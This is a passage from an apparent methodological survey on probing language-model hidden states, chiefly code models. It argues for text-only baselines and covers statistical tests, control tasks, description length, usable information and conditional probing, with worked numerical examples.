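*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) uses the 1/K baseline, where K is the number of candidates in the prompt. Its prompts pair eight entities with eight tasks, drawn from a pool of 25 words, and then ask for the task of one entity. Guessing from the pool is right 1/25 = 4% of the time, and guessing among the eight tasks in the prompt is right 1/8 = 12.5% of the time. The prompt can't contain more candidates than the pool, so 1/K is never lower than one over the pool size and is usually much higher. A probe with 12% accuracy would be three times better than the 4% baseline, but it might have detected only which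 words were in the prompt.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, probed four code models for the final value of a variable in real Python programs, and the stricter baseline changed the conclusion. On three of the four models, the probes scored 2.8 to 3.7 times the chance level for the full set of values. But they scored only 0.9 to 1.2 times the present-set baseline, which was about 0.31, and the confidence intervals included no difference.

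The number of candidates, K, varies between programs, so the baseline is the average of 1/K rather than one over the average K. With two candidates in one program and eight in another, the baseline is (1/2 + 1/8)/2 = 0.31, while one over the average of five would give 0.20. A program's chance level is 1/K only if the answer is among the candidates. In the `total_price` program from the first section, the numbers in the text are 0, 3, 4 and 5. A random guess among them has a one-in-four chance of giving the final value of `p`, which is 5, but can never give the final value of `total`, which is 12.

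Text alone can do better than 1/K. For example, a rule that always picks the last number in the text would get `p` right every time in programs like this one. To control for such rules in *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli and colleagues keep the eight pairs and their order fixed and ask about each entity in turn. A probe that depends only on which tasks are present, or on which came last, gives the same answer to all eight questions and gets exactly one right, an accuracy of 0.125. Across 16 models, the probes' accuracy on this test ranged from 0.11 to 0.98, and 15 were above 0.125, so most of those probes did depend on the question. Without such a control, one would need to train a text classifier as well as calculate 1/K.

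### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a test set has 1,000 variable uses, half of type `int` and half of type `str`. In 700 of them, the window gives away the type, as `range(` does. In the other 300, which are also half and half, the window contains no clue. A baseline that gets all of the 700 right and guesses on the rest has an accuracy of

0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.85

A probe with an accuracy of 0.87 that gets the same 700 right must also get 170 of the other 300, or 0.57, which is barely better than guessing. Under the same assumption, a probe with an accuracy of 0.97 would get 270 of the 300, or 0.90. The two probes differ by 10 points on the full test set but by 33 points on the cases where the text doesn't help.

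In real data, the 700 cases are not labeled. One approximation is to rank the test examples by the baseline's confidence and compare the two classifiers on those where it is least confident. Selecting the examples the baseline got wrong would be unfair, because its accuracy on them is zero by definition.

Is the lead of 0.87 over 0.85 more than luck? Both classifiers labelled the same examples, so the researcher can count how often each was right:

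| | Baseline right | Baseline wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe right | 780 | 90 |
| Probe wrong | 70 | 60 |

The 840 cases in which both are right or both are wrong say nothing about which is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 160, the discordant cases. If the classifiers were equally good, each discordant case would be equally likely to go either way. With b cases that only the probe gets right and c that only the baseline gets right, the statistic is

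(b − c)² / (b + c) = (90 − 70)² / 160 = 2.5

For one degree of freedom, this gives a p-value of about 0.11, so a difference at least this large would turn up in roughly one test in nine between equally good classifiers. The usual 5% threshold requires a statistic of 3.84. With twice as many examples in the same proportions, the statistic would be 5.0 and p about 0.03. The probe with an accuracy of 0.97 passes the threshold without more examples. If it is right on 135 of the baseline's 150 errors and wrong on 15 examples that the baseline guesses correctly, the statistic is 96.

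*Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026) compares a classifier for spoken emphasis with a lookup that always gives a word its default label, on the same 89,935 words. When the two disagree, the classifier is right 51.4% of the time, the lookup is right 30.8% of the time, and both are wrong the other 17.8%. These percentages give a better idea of how much the context adds than a significance test does, because even a trivial difference can be statistically significant on a test set that large.

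McNemar's test assumes the examples are independent, which is doubtful when one program supplies 20 variable uses. It also applies only to right-or-wrong decisions, not to AUROC or average precision. A paired bootstrap avoids both problems. The researcher draws programs at random with replacement, calculates both classifiers' scores on the resulting sample, records the difference, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences gives a confidence interval. Vasson and colleagues resample whole groups of related files this way.

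### Where recent studies set the bar

Most of the clearest examples come from studies of ordinary language. In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) train a probe to distinguish ten emotions. The probe reaches 63.6% accuracy and a TF-IDF classifier reaches 54.6%, while chance is 10%. The text classifier therefore accounts for 44.6 of the 53.6 points by which the probe beats chance.

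Kazei requires a probe to beat the strongest of four baselines by more than the variation between test folds. The baselines start with the words of the question and add its topic and an annotator's estimate of its difficulty. For one small model, a probe that predicts whether the model will refuse or give a wrong answer beats the strongest baseline by 7.4 points. The probe for correct answers leads by 2.4 points, but its accuracy varies by 3 to 6 points between folds, so Kazei doesn't count that lead as evidence.

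A fixed margin is simpler. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, studies pairs of sentences such as lying to protect a brother and lying to humiliate him, and requires the probe to beat a TF-IDF classifier by at least 10 percentage points. This guards against reading too much into small gaps, but the right margin depends on how much room the baseline leaves. In the invented example the bar would be 0.95. A probe with an accuracy of 0.94 would fail, even though it could be right on 240 of the 300 hard cases, and with a baseline above 0.90 no probe could ever pass. It helps to report the share of the baseline's errors that the probe removes as well:

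(probe accuracy − baseline accuracy) / (1 − baseline accuracy)

This comes to 13% for the probe at 0.87, 60% at 0.94 and 80% at 0.97.

An average score can also hide labels that can be predicted from the text alone. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) probes for the kind of reasoning step a model is writing, such as breaking a problem into parts. On average, the probe beats the better of two text classifiers in all three models. But the text classifier is slightly better at detecting when a model is breaking a problem into parts, because models tend to introduce that step with stock phrases. A type probe could easily have the same problem if `bool` variables have names that reveal their type and `float` variables do not.

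### What a paper should report

A reader can judge a comparison between a probe and its baseline if the paper gives:

- the exact text the baseline received, including whether it contained comments and the target name, and where it ended relative to the readout position
- the order of the prompt, if the model was filling a gap
- the features, the classifier, the settings tried and the number of labelled examples, for both the probe and the baseline
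- how the authors chose the layer, and whether the test data played any part in it
- how they detected duplicates, and whether files from one project could be on both sides of the split
- the score of every baseline they tried, at every window size, along with the average of 1/K if the answer can appear in the prompt
- the scores for each label separately
- the four counts of examples that both classifiers, only the probe, only the baseline, or neither got right, with a confidence interval based on resampling programs.

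## What random labels, untrained models and embedding layers leave untested

Many probing studies restrict the probe, or compare it with one trained on random labels, on an untrained model or on the embedding layer, without ever training a text classifier. Each of these controls tests for a real problem, but a probe can pass all of them by copying a single neighbouring token.

A single neighbouring token can determine a label. In Python, a name such as `count` can be a plain variable or, as in `self.count`, an attribute of an object. Outside import statements, it is an attribute exactly when the token before it is a dot. Suppose that every name in the data is an attribute half the time, and that the tokenizer keeps the dot separate. A text classifier that sees only the previous token then labels every example correctly. A linear probe does too if the model has copied the previous token into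 the hidden state. The neighbouring-word experiment by Kunz and Kuhlmann suggests that models often do this.

### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worried that a probe might memorise a label for each word. Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, which it keeps wherever it occurs. A probe can only learn this task by recognising words and memorising their labels. They define

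selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Their real task was to label English words with 45 parts of speech, using the first context layer of ELMo.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 units can memorise random labels for most of the text, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes. It also often mislabelled words like "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural proper nouns. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it was combining separate cues, the final "s" and the signs of a proper noun, which the linear probe was less able to do.

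Selectivity can also distinguish representations that give a probe similar accuracy. A linear probe had nearly the same accuracy on ELMo's second context layer (96.6%) as on an untrained network that received ELMo's word embeddings (96.3%), but selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Word identity was therefore harder to use in the trained layer, and the probe did just as well without it. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe must have relied on something the model learned in training. This is a good argument against memorised words as the explanation, but the probe could still have used the identity of neighbouring words. Kunz and Kuhlmann could identify the previous word from ELMo's second layer 35% of the time.

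The attribute label passes this control because the random labels match the real ones only in number and frequencies. The control score is therefore the same for every property with the same label frequencies. If a probe is equally accurate on the attribute label and on a property that takes real computation, its selectivity is also equal. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) goes too far when it takes high selectivity to mean that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property.

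Low selectivity can also mislead. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports negative selectivity throughout training for the length and depth of grammatical dependencies in two language models. Both properties depend more on context than on the word itself, so the probes memorised random labels for words more easily than they predicted the true ones. Dropping every property with low selectivity would exclude some of the most interesting ones to probe for.

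The control score also depends on the model's weights, not just the probe's capacity. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) ran a part-of-speech control task on the language model GPT-2. A linear probe scored 48.8% with the trained weights and 35.8% with random ones.

Training and testing a probe on different words prevents it from scoring well by memorising them. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, argues that control tasks are then unnecessary. This is right for memorisation, but if a researcher splits the attribute data by name, the dot before each name still appears in both the training and test sets, so a probe could still use it.

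A control task can detect a textual shortcut if the researcher designs it around that shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe might only detect position. The study shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so the control probe can learn only from position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in the other.

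For code, one could shuffle the real labels among examples with the same previous token. Every name after a dot is an attribute, so shuffling would leave the attribute labels unchanged. The control probe would do as well as the real one, so selectivity would be zero. This only works for short windows of preceding tokens, because longer ones rarely occur twice.

### Untrained models

Another common control runs the probe on a model with the same architecture but random weights. If the probe does much better on the trained model, its score there can't come entirely from the architecture and the probe's own learning.

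Kunz and Kuhlmann reviewed four kinds of baseline: random word vectors, random labels, embedding layers and untrained models. They consider the untrained model stronger than the other three because its attention or recurrence also mixes neighbouring words into each vector. However, a trained model may just be better at this mixing. In an untrained transformer, attention usually spreads over many tokens, so the previous token is a small part of an average. A trained head can put nearly all its weight on that token. A probe for the attribute label would therefore do much better after training, even if the model had learned only to copy the previous token.

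Hernández López, Weyssow and colleagues (2022), in *AST-Probe*, used this control on code models. Their probe reconstructs a program's whole syntax tree, and they score it with F1, which combines precision and recall, here over the nodes of the tree. These are their results on Python:

| Source of the vectors | Training data | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CodeBERT's embedding layer | Code and documentation | 0.357 |
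| The same embeddings with random layers above | None for the layers | 0.371 |
| CodeBERTa | Code and documentation | 0.668 |
| RoBERTa | English text | 0.684 |
| CodeBERT | Code and documentation | 0.751 |

Hernández López and colleagues take the gap between the first two rows and the others as proof that their probe is valid. The gap does show that training made the tree much easier to recover. RoBERTa's score is harder to interpret. They conclude that a model trained on English can still capture some of the syntax of code, but RoBERTa may also have learned from English to encode nearby tokens precisely, which would help with code as well.

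An untrained baseline's accuracy also depends on which weights are random. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word embeddings, and their untrained network came within a point of the trained layers. Li and colleagues randomised all of GPT-2, and the accuracy of their linear probe for parts of speech fell from 89.6% to 38.8%. The two studies used different models and data, so the comparison isn't clean, but random embeddings remove any resemblance between the vectors of similar words, which makes a fully random model much easier to beat.

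### The embedding layer

A probe on the embedding layer gets the token's vector before any attention step. If a probe on a later layer scores higher, the token's identity alone isn't enough to explain the later probe's score.

For the attribute label, the embedding-layer control produces the largest possible gap, 50 points, and the dot before the name accounts for all of it. The embedding of `count` is the same in `count` and `self.count`, so a probe on it is right half the time, while the probe on the hidden state is always right.

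*Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, the study of spoken emphasis from the previous section, reports that a linear probe with three labels was right 62.9% of the time on a model's embedding layer and 66.7% on its best later layer. The study correctly concludes that the later layer contains information beyond the identity of the word. But a recurrent network trained from scratch on random word vectors reached 66.6% without any language model. The comparison somewhat favours the recurrent network, which was a more powerful classifier than the probe and had the whole sentence as input. Even so, beating the embedding layer by about four points doesn't show that the model had gone beyond what a classifier could learn from the text.

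The embedding baseline in *AST-Probe* is better than most in this respect, because the probe compares the vectors of adjacent tokens and so has two neighbouring tokens as input even on the embedding layer. However, neither of the study's baselines is a classifier on a wider window of tokens.

### Smaller probes and less training data

Researchers also restrict the probe by making it linear or training it on few examples. If the model has already computed the property, the restricted probe should outperform a baseline by a wider margin.

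Kunz and Kuhlmann tested this on two grammatical tasks: naming the dependency between two words, such as subject and verb, and deciding whether one word depends on the other. They compared BERT's embedding layer with layer 6, its best layer for these tasks, and varied the training set from 64 to 4,096 examples. The embedding layer did better with up to 1,024 examples for dependency labels and up to 512 for word pairs. Layer 6 did better only with more data. When they reduced the number of hidden units, the gap between the layers shrank to almost nothing.

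Restricting the probe therefore had the opposite of the expected effect. Kunz and Kuhlmann suggest that a probe first learns the simplest cues, such as the link between "the" and its noun, and that common words are easiest to recognise before attention has mixed them with others. The length of the vectors can also matter. With small training sets, ELMo's word embeddings did worse than its first context layer. Kunz and Kuhlmann then joined each embedding to a copy of itself, which doubled its length without adding information. These longer embeddings did better than the first context layer when the probe was trained on up to 2,048 examples.

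Hewitt and Liang cite an earlier, contrary result from Zhang and Bowman, who found that a trained model clearly outperformed an untrained one only when they cut the probe's training data. Zhang and Bowman compared against an untrained model rather than an embedding layer, so both results can be true. But the two results make it hard to say in general what a good score from a restricted probe means.

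A linear probe could still learn the attribute label under any of these restrictions. The label depends only on whether the previous token is a dot, so a handful of examples is enough. But a probe on the embedding layer would stay at 50% accuracy no matter how much training data it had.

### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with a measure that includes the effort of learning the task. Suppose two people have the hidden states, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, so a confident, accurate probe makes the message short.

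The receiver also needs the probe. In the online version of the measure, the sender transmits the labels in blocks, and after each block both people train the same probe on everything sent so far. The total is

description length = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(correct label)

Here t₁ is the size of the first block, which they send without a probe, and K is the number of possible labels. The sum covers all later examples, with p taken from the probe trained on the earlier blocks. The total is small when the probe can learn the pattern from little data. A second version, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, gave similar results.

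Description length corrects some misleading accuracies. On ELMo's embedding layer, a probe with two hidden layers had 93.7% accuracy on parts of speech and 96.3% on random labels assigned to words. By accuracy, the embeddings seem to encode the random labels better, but the description length was 302 kilobits for the random labels and only 173 for the real ones. Accuracy was higher on the random labels for eight of ten probe designs, while description length was shorter for the real labels in all ten. Description length also separates trained from randomised models more clearly. On a different part-of-speech dataset, the trained model had 97.8% accuracy and a description length of 192 kilobits, compared with 95.7% and 294 kilobits for the randomised model.

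Description length measures how strong a pattern is, whatever the reason for it. Suppose there are 1,000 names to label as attributes or variables, and the first block has 10. Those 10 labels take 10 bits to send. If the probe has then learned that attributes follow a dot, and gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, the other 990 take 0.0145 bits each. The total is about 24 bits, compared with 1,000 for sending every label without a probe. A rule that depends on one neighbouring token gets an excellent score because it is easy to learn. One could also calculate the description length for a text classifier and compare the two.

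| Control | Explanation it addresses | Why the attribute label passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random label for each word | The probe memorised a label for each name | The control score doesn't depend on how the real labels arise |
| Untrained model | The architecture and the probe are enough | Training can make the previous token easier to recover |
| Embedding layer | The token's own identity is enough | The same name occurs with both labels |
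| Smaller probe or less data | The probe learned a complicated rule by itself | The rule needs one feature and few examples |
| Description length | The probe needed a lot of data or a large set of weights | The probe learns the rule almost at once |

Kunz and Kuhlmann doubted that any baseline could reject the context-only hypothesis while nobody fully understands what the representation contains. In their view, a restricted probe measures only how easy a task is to learn from the hidden states. Their doubt may be too pessimistic about text classifiers, which test the hypothesis more directly, but even a text classifier can rule out only the cues it can use.

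### What TypeProbe controls for

The variable-type study by Gorgone and Carcassi shows how much can depend on the choice of control. They probed two code models, SantaCoder and CodeLlama, on 90,000 programs in each of three forms: Java, Python with type annotations and Python without them. Each program defines two functions and calls one of them, but the prompt omits the part of the called function's name that would identify it. The functions take different types of input, so the argument's type determines which function is correct. The main probe predicts which of eight types the argument has.

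Two of the usual controls would be useless here because the hidden state always comes from the same marker. Hewitt and Liang's control task would give every program the same random label, and a probe on the embedding layer would get the same input for every program. Gorgone and Carcassi instead give each program its own random label. They consider this a reasonable approximation of the original control task because their programs have random names and values, which leaves little to memorise.

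With a separate random label for each program, however, there is no pattern to learn, so any probe on any model will be close to chance on held-out programs. Chance is 1/8, or 12.5%, and their control was close to it. Selectivity is then just accuracy minus 12.5 points, with a maximum of 87.5. In the first version of the experiment, CodeLlama's tokenizer split the marker into four tokens, so the readout position was wrong. The control could not have revealed this error, because it would have been at chance either way. Reviewers raised tokenization as a possible problem, and fixing it improved the probe's accuracy.

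The probes did very well on the language they were trained on. Gorgone and Carcassi also tested them on programs with misleading names, such as `var_str` for a variable that is not a string.

| Model | Programs | Selectivity, random names | Selectivity, misleading names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SantaCoder | Java | 87 | 71 |
| SantaCoder | Python with annotations | 86 | 70 |
| SantaCoder | Python without annotations | 85 | 76 |
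| CodeLlama | Java | 87 | 74 |
| CodeLlama | Python with annotations | 86 | 64 |
| CodeLlama | Python without annotations | 84 | 61 |

The random names rule out one important textual explanation, that the probe learned which names programmers give to which types. The misleading names lower the scores by 9 to 23 points but leave them far above zero, so most of the information comes from something other than the names.

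Replacing a variable's name with a misleading one leaves other cues to its type in the prompt. In Java and annotated Python, the type's name is in the text. In Python without annotations, the argument's value can reveal the type. The Python example that Gorgone and Carcassi print has `n = 30328` on the line before the call, about ten tokens before the readout position. A string would have quotation marks, a `float` a decimal point and a list square brackets.

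Results on two harder tasks suggest that such cues matter. One probe predicts which function the program calls, which requires matching the argument's type to the function's input. On Python without annotations, its selectivity was 4 for SantaCoder and 12 for CodeLlama, out of a possible 50. On Java, which spells out the types, it was 47 and 50. Another probe predicts the type that the call returns. On Python without annotations, its selectivity was 40 and 44, or accuracies of about 52% and 56%. Although there are eight possible types, there are only two functions, so a probe that detected both return types and guessed between them would be right at least half the time.

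The best evidence for something more general comes from testing across languages. Gorgone and Carcassi trained probes for the argument's type on Python without annotations and tested them on Java. Selectivity was 73 for SantaCoder and 47 for CodeLlama, and fell to 53 and 28 with misleading names. Because the training code had no type annotations, the probes can't have learned to look for a declaration such as `int n`, but they could still have learned to recognise values. Whole numbers and quoted strings look the same in both languages, and `True` differs from `true` only in its capital letter.

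Lists would be a better test, because a list written as `["a", "b"]` in Python becomes `Arrays.asList("a", "b")` in Java. When Gorgone and Carcassi transferred the return-type probe from Python to Java, SantaCoder still separated most of the basic and list types, which is hard to explain by matching brackets alone. CodeLlama tended to overpredict `int`. The paper doesn't compare either model with a text classifier, an untrained model or an embedding layer. Training a classifier on the text of the unannotated Python prompts and testing it on the Java ones would show how much of the 73 and 47 points comes from the way the values are written.

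## What follows when a baseline matches the probe, and when it does not

A probe and a text classifier trained on the same examples may score the same or differently, but neither result by itself shows whether the model has computed the property.

### When the scores match

If the baseline does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the hidden state contains anything beyond the text the baseline received. In the `range(` example, one probe might detect those two tokens, while another might detect a type the model traced from `n = int(input())`. Both would predict "integer" every time for variables that follow `range(` in working programs.

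The model may still have the property when a baseline matches the probe. It may have copied the tokens and also computed the type. The type may also be in a form that a linear probe can't read, or in the hidden state of a different token.

A probe can do worse than a baseline that has less information. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, trained classifiers to predict parts of speech in eleven languages. For Turkish, a deep probe on a multilingual version of BERT left 0.36 bits of uncertainty per word, while a classifier on fastText word vectors, which ignore the sentence, left 0.23. The BERT vector should contain at least as much information, because in principle one can identify the word from it. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the probe's worse result to the difficulty of learning to do this from a finite training set.

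Telling whether a probe depends on copied text or on a computed property requires examples where the two disagree. A counterfactual edit provides them by changing the label while leaving most of the program unchanged.

### When the probe is ahead

Suppose that a probe predicts whether a variable is an `int` or a `float`, and that its readout position is the last `side` in this program:

```python
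side = sqrt(area)
rows = int(side)
print(side)
```

The baseline gets only `print(side`, and the probe beats it over many such programs. There are three possible explanations:

- The hidden state carries text from outside the window. Attention has copied `sqrt` from the first line, and the probe has learned that `sqrt` goes with `float`.
- The hidden state encodes the same words in a more useful form. For example, the model's vector for `side` may resemble those for `width` and `length`, which helps if only those two names occurred in the training examples.
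- The model has computed the type, by connecting `side` to the line that assigns it.

To test the first explanation against the second, one can run the model on the window alone and train a new probe on the resulting hidden states. If the new probe still beats the baseline, its advantage can't depend on `sqrt`, because the model never received it. If the advantage disappears, the outside text probably mattered, but this is weaker evidence because models learn from whole files, and an isolated fragment might produce poor hidden states for other reasons.

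The second and third explanations predict different learning curves. If the probe leads because it has better word vectors, its lead should shrink as labels are added, or if the baseline gets pretrained token embeddings. If a gap remains after both curves level off, better word vectors are a less likely explanation. The online description length from the previous section summarises a learning curve in one number, since Voita and Titov relate it to the area under the curve.

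Extending the baseline to the whole prefix helps separate the first explanation from the third. If the baseline then matches the probe, cues in the earlier text are enough to explain the probe's accuracy. If it still falls short, those cues may be present but the baseline's classifier may have been unable to use them. In this program, both `sqrt` and `int` occur before the readout position, and n-gram counts don't show which of them produced `side`. Swapping the two function names makes `side` an `int` without adding or removing any words, so a probe that responds only to the presence of `sqrt` would still predict `float`.

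*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) studies a model that writes programs to steer a robot around a grid. The model's hidden states might record only the program text, leaving the probe to work out the robot's position itself. To test this, Jin and Rinard kept the programs the same and trained new probes to predict where the robot would be if the instructions had different meanings. If the hidden states held only a record of the text, the new probes should do about as well as the original ones, but they did worse.

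### Why an ideal reader of the text never loses

The hidden state is a function of the prefix, which limits what any gap can show. Let X be the prefix, H the hidden state at its last token and Y the label. The mutual information I(Y;X) is the average number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. One can split the information in X and H together in two ways:

I(Y; X, H) = I(Y; X) + I(Y; H | X)

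I(Y; X, H) = I(Y; H) + I(Y; X | H)

The term I(Y; H | X) is what H adds for someone who already knows X. It is zero, because anyone with the prefix and the model's weights can calculate H. Setting the two right-hand sides equal gives

I(Y; H) = I(Y; X) − I(Y; X | H) ≤ I(Y; X)

since mutual information is never negative. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, according to which processing data can't add information about something else. It holds for any label, even one like Di Cicco's, which depends on code the model has not yet written.

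The same limit applies to accuracy. A probe cannot be more accurate than the best possible classifier that reads the whole prefix, because running the model on the prefix and then applying the probe is itself one way to classify the prefix.

When a probe beats a text baseline, that baseline is therefore restricted, either in how much of the text it sees or in how well it can use it. A local window leaves out part of X, so H may contain more information about the label than the window does. A classifier that gets the whole prefix has all the information, so the probe can beat it only because the information is easier to use in H.

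The inequality becomes an equality if H identifies the prefix, because then I(Y; X | H) is zero too. Pimentel and colleagues had to assume that each of BERT's vectors is unique. For left-to-right transformers, *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* supports the proof mentioned earlier with billions of comparisons across six models. Those comparisons found no two prompts with the same hidden state. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm for reconstructing the prompt from the hidden states at every position. The last hidden state alone is enough in principle, but the paper leaves an efficient method for that case to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) similarly argues that GPT-2's hidden states have only one correct reconstruction, which is hard to compute efficiently.

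### Learning the task or finding the structure

Hewitt and Liang asked whether an accurate probe shows that a representation encodes linguistic structure, or whether the probe has "just learned the task". Pimentel and colleagues conclude from the data-processing argument that this is a false dichotomy, because there is no difference between the two if probing means estimating I(Y;H).

"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" also recommends using the most accurate probe available, however complex. On average, a probe's cross-entropy can't be lower than the uncertainty about the label that remains once the hidden states are known, so every probe gives a lower limit on the mutual information between the hidden states and the label, and the best probe gives the closest one. But the hidden states contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does. With perfect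 probes, the lead over a classifier given only the word would therefore measure how much the rest of the sentence matters for the task, which is a fact about language, not BERT.

In the experiments, BERT's lead over the fastText vectors was small. It was ahead on parts of speech in only five of the eleven languages, by less than 9% of the total uncertainty. It was ahead on labelling grammatical dependencies in all eleven, but by at most about 12%.

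The best reply is that mutual information is the wrong quantity. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) compares a document with an encrypted copy of it. Both have the same mutual information with the document's topic, because the definition allows unlimited computation, including breaking the encryption, but the encrypted copy is less useful. Similarly, a model can do useful work by making a property of the text easier to extract.

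*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) introduced a measure that takes this work into account. The researcher first chooses a family of classifiers, such as all linear ones. Let U(Y | R) be the lowest average cross-entropy that any classifier in the family can reach with R as its input, and U(Y) the lowest it can reach with no input. Then

usable information from R = U(Y) − U(Y | R)

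If the family contains every possible classifier, usable information is the same as ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, processing the input can increase usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that this doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, because processing only makes existing information more usable, just as embeddings are easier to learn from than n-grams.

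Here is a small example:

```python
a = True
b = False
c = a != b
```

`c` is `True` when exactly one of `a` and `b` is `True`. The text determines `c`, so if the four combinations of `a` and `b` are equally common, the mutual information is 1 bit. A logistic regression on `a` and `b`, with `True` coded as 1 and `False` as 0, has a lowest possible cross-entropy of 1 bit, the same as with no input, because neither value is related to `c` on its own. The usable information is therefore zero.

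Suppose next that a feed-forward step adds a third number to the hidden state, ab, which is 1 only when both values are `True`. Then

c = a + b − 2ab

This is a weighted sum of three numbers, so a linear probe can predict `c` with cross-entropy arbitrarily close to zero. The usable information has risen from 0 to 1 bit, while the mutual information hasn't changed.

The weak point of this reply is that the result depends on which family of classifiers the researcher chooses. A text classifier with a feature for each combination of values would also reach 1 bit, and the model's advantage would disappear. Hewitt and colleagues say that researchers should choose the family for reasons outside the theory. One such reason for choosing linear probes is that the next attention step also begins with linear functions of the rescaled hidden state, so it could also read a property that a linear probe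 can read.

Pimentel and colleagues accept that BERT may make syntax easier to extract, and that simple probes have the advantage of revealing whether later processing could easily use the information. They object that nobody had rigorously defined ease of extraction, although they mention usable information as a possible exception. The disagreement is therefore narrower than their conclusion suggests. If a probe beats a text baseline, the result is evidence about the representation, as long as the researcher claims only that the kind of classifier used can read the property more easily from the hidden state than from that form of the text.

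### Conditional probing

Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's can hide what the hidden state adds. Hewitt and colleagues therefore propose conditional probing. They train one probe on the baseline features B joined to the hidden state H, and another on B joined to a list of zeros, which keeps the input the same length. The result is

conditional gain = score(B and H) − score(B and zeros)

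Suppose a researcher has 1,000 variables, half of them Booleans, and wants to predict which ones they are. The local window gives away the answer for 800 and contains no clue for the other 200, so a baseline that guesses on those has an accuracy of 0.90. Here are three hidden states the model might have, with probes that also guess when they have no clue:

| The hidden state gives the answer for | Probe alone | Probe minus baseline | Both inputs | Conditional gain |
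| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same 800 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 600 of the 800, and the other 200 | 0.90 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Only the other 200 | 0.60 | −0.30 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The second and third hidden states both supply every answer missing from the window, but subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's gives the first two states the same result and makes the third look like a failure. In the second row, the probe and baseline scores are equal even though the hidden state contains information the baseline lacks.

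The method changed a finding about parts of speech. Hewitt and colleagues used the embedding layer as B and linear probes, and measured usable information in bits. Subtracting the embedding layer's score put ELMo's two context layers ahead by 0.20 and 0.16 bits on coarse parts of speech, so the second layer seemed to have lost some of the information. The conditional gains were 0.22 and 0.20 bits, which halves the difference between the two layers. Much of what the second layer had lost was already available from the word itself. In RoBERTa, information about parts of speech also seemed to fade in the later layers, but the part that the embeddings couldn't supply lasted much deeper into the network.

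In theory, the conditional gain is never smaller than the difference found by subtraction, because a probe with both inputs can always ignore B. For sentiment in ELMo's first context layer, however, the gain was 0.17 bits and the difference was 0.18, presumably because of estimation error. Estimation error could be a bigger problem with code, where B might have 30,000 n-gram features and the combined probe could easily overfit.

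Applying the method to a context-only baseline would mean replacing the embedding layer with features of the window or prefix. A positive gain would have the same three possible explanations as a probe's ordinary lead over a baseline. If B is the whole prefix, the conditional mutual information is zero, as the derivation showed, so any gain means only that the information is easier to access.

The gain can also attribute to the hidden state information that the probe gets only by combining it with the baseline's features. In the `a != b` example, let B contain the values of `a` and `b`, and let H contain only their product. B alone has no usable information about `c` and H alone has 0.31 bits, but together they have 1 bit, so the conditional gain is 1 bit. The score of the probe on H alone is therefore worth reporting as well.

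### Decodable and used

Even when every comparison suggests that the model has computed a property, the model may not use that property to write code. Researchers test this by interfering with the model and checking whether its output changes.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, probed small transformers trained on balanced brackets, such as `([{}])`. To choose the right closing bracket, a model must find the most recent bracket that is still open. It doesn't need the depth, meaning the number of open brackets, but Sharma and colleagues could still decode it. In one model, their probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth. They also decoded the distance between brackets in the parse tree, though less accurately.

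They then removed the directions the probes relied on from the hidden states. Removing the depth directions did not change accuracy in four models trained on harder versions of the task. Removing two distance directions had no measurable effect in the main model, while removing two random directions lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average. By contrast, when they stopped each closing bracket from attending to its matching opening bracket, accuracy on pairs at least ten positions apart fell by 97 points. Blocking a random connection lowered accuracy by about one point.

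So these models relied on looking up a single earlier token but didn't need the more abstract properties in their hidden states. A context-only baseline can't show what a model relies on, because it only tests where a probe's accuracy might come from.

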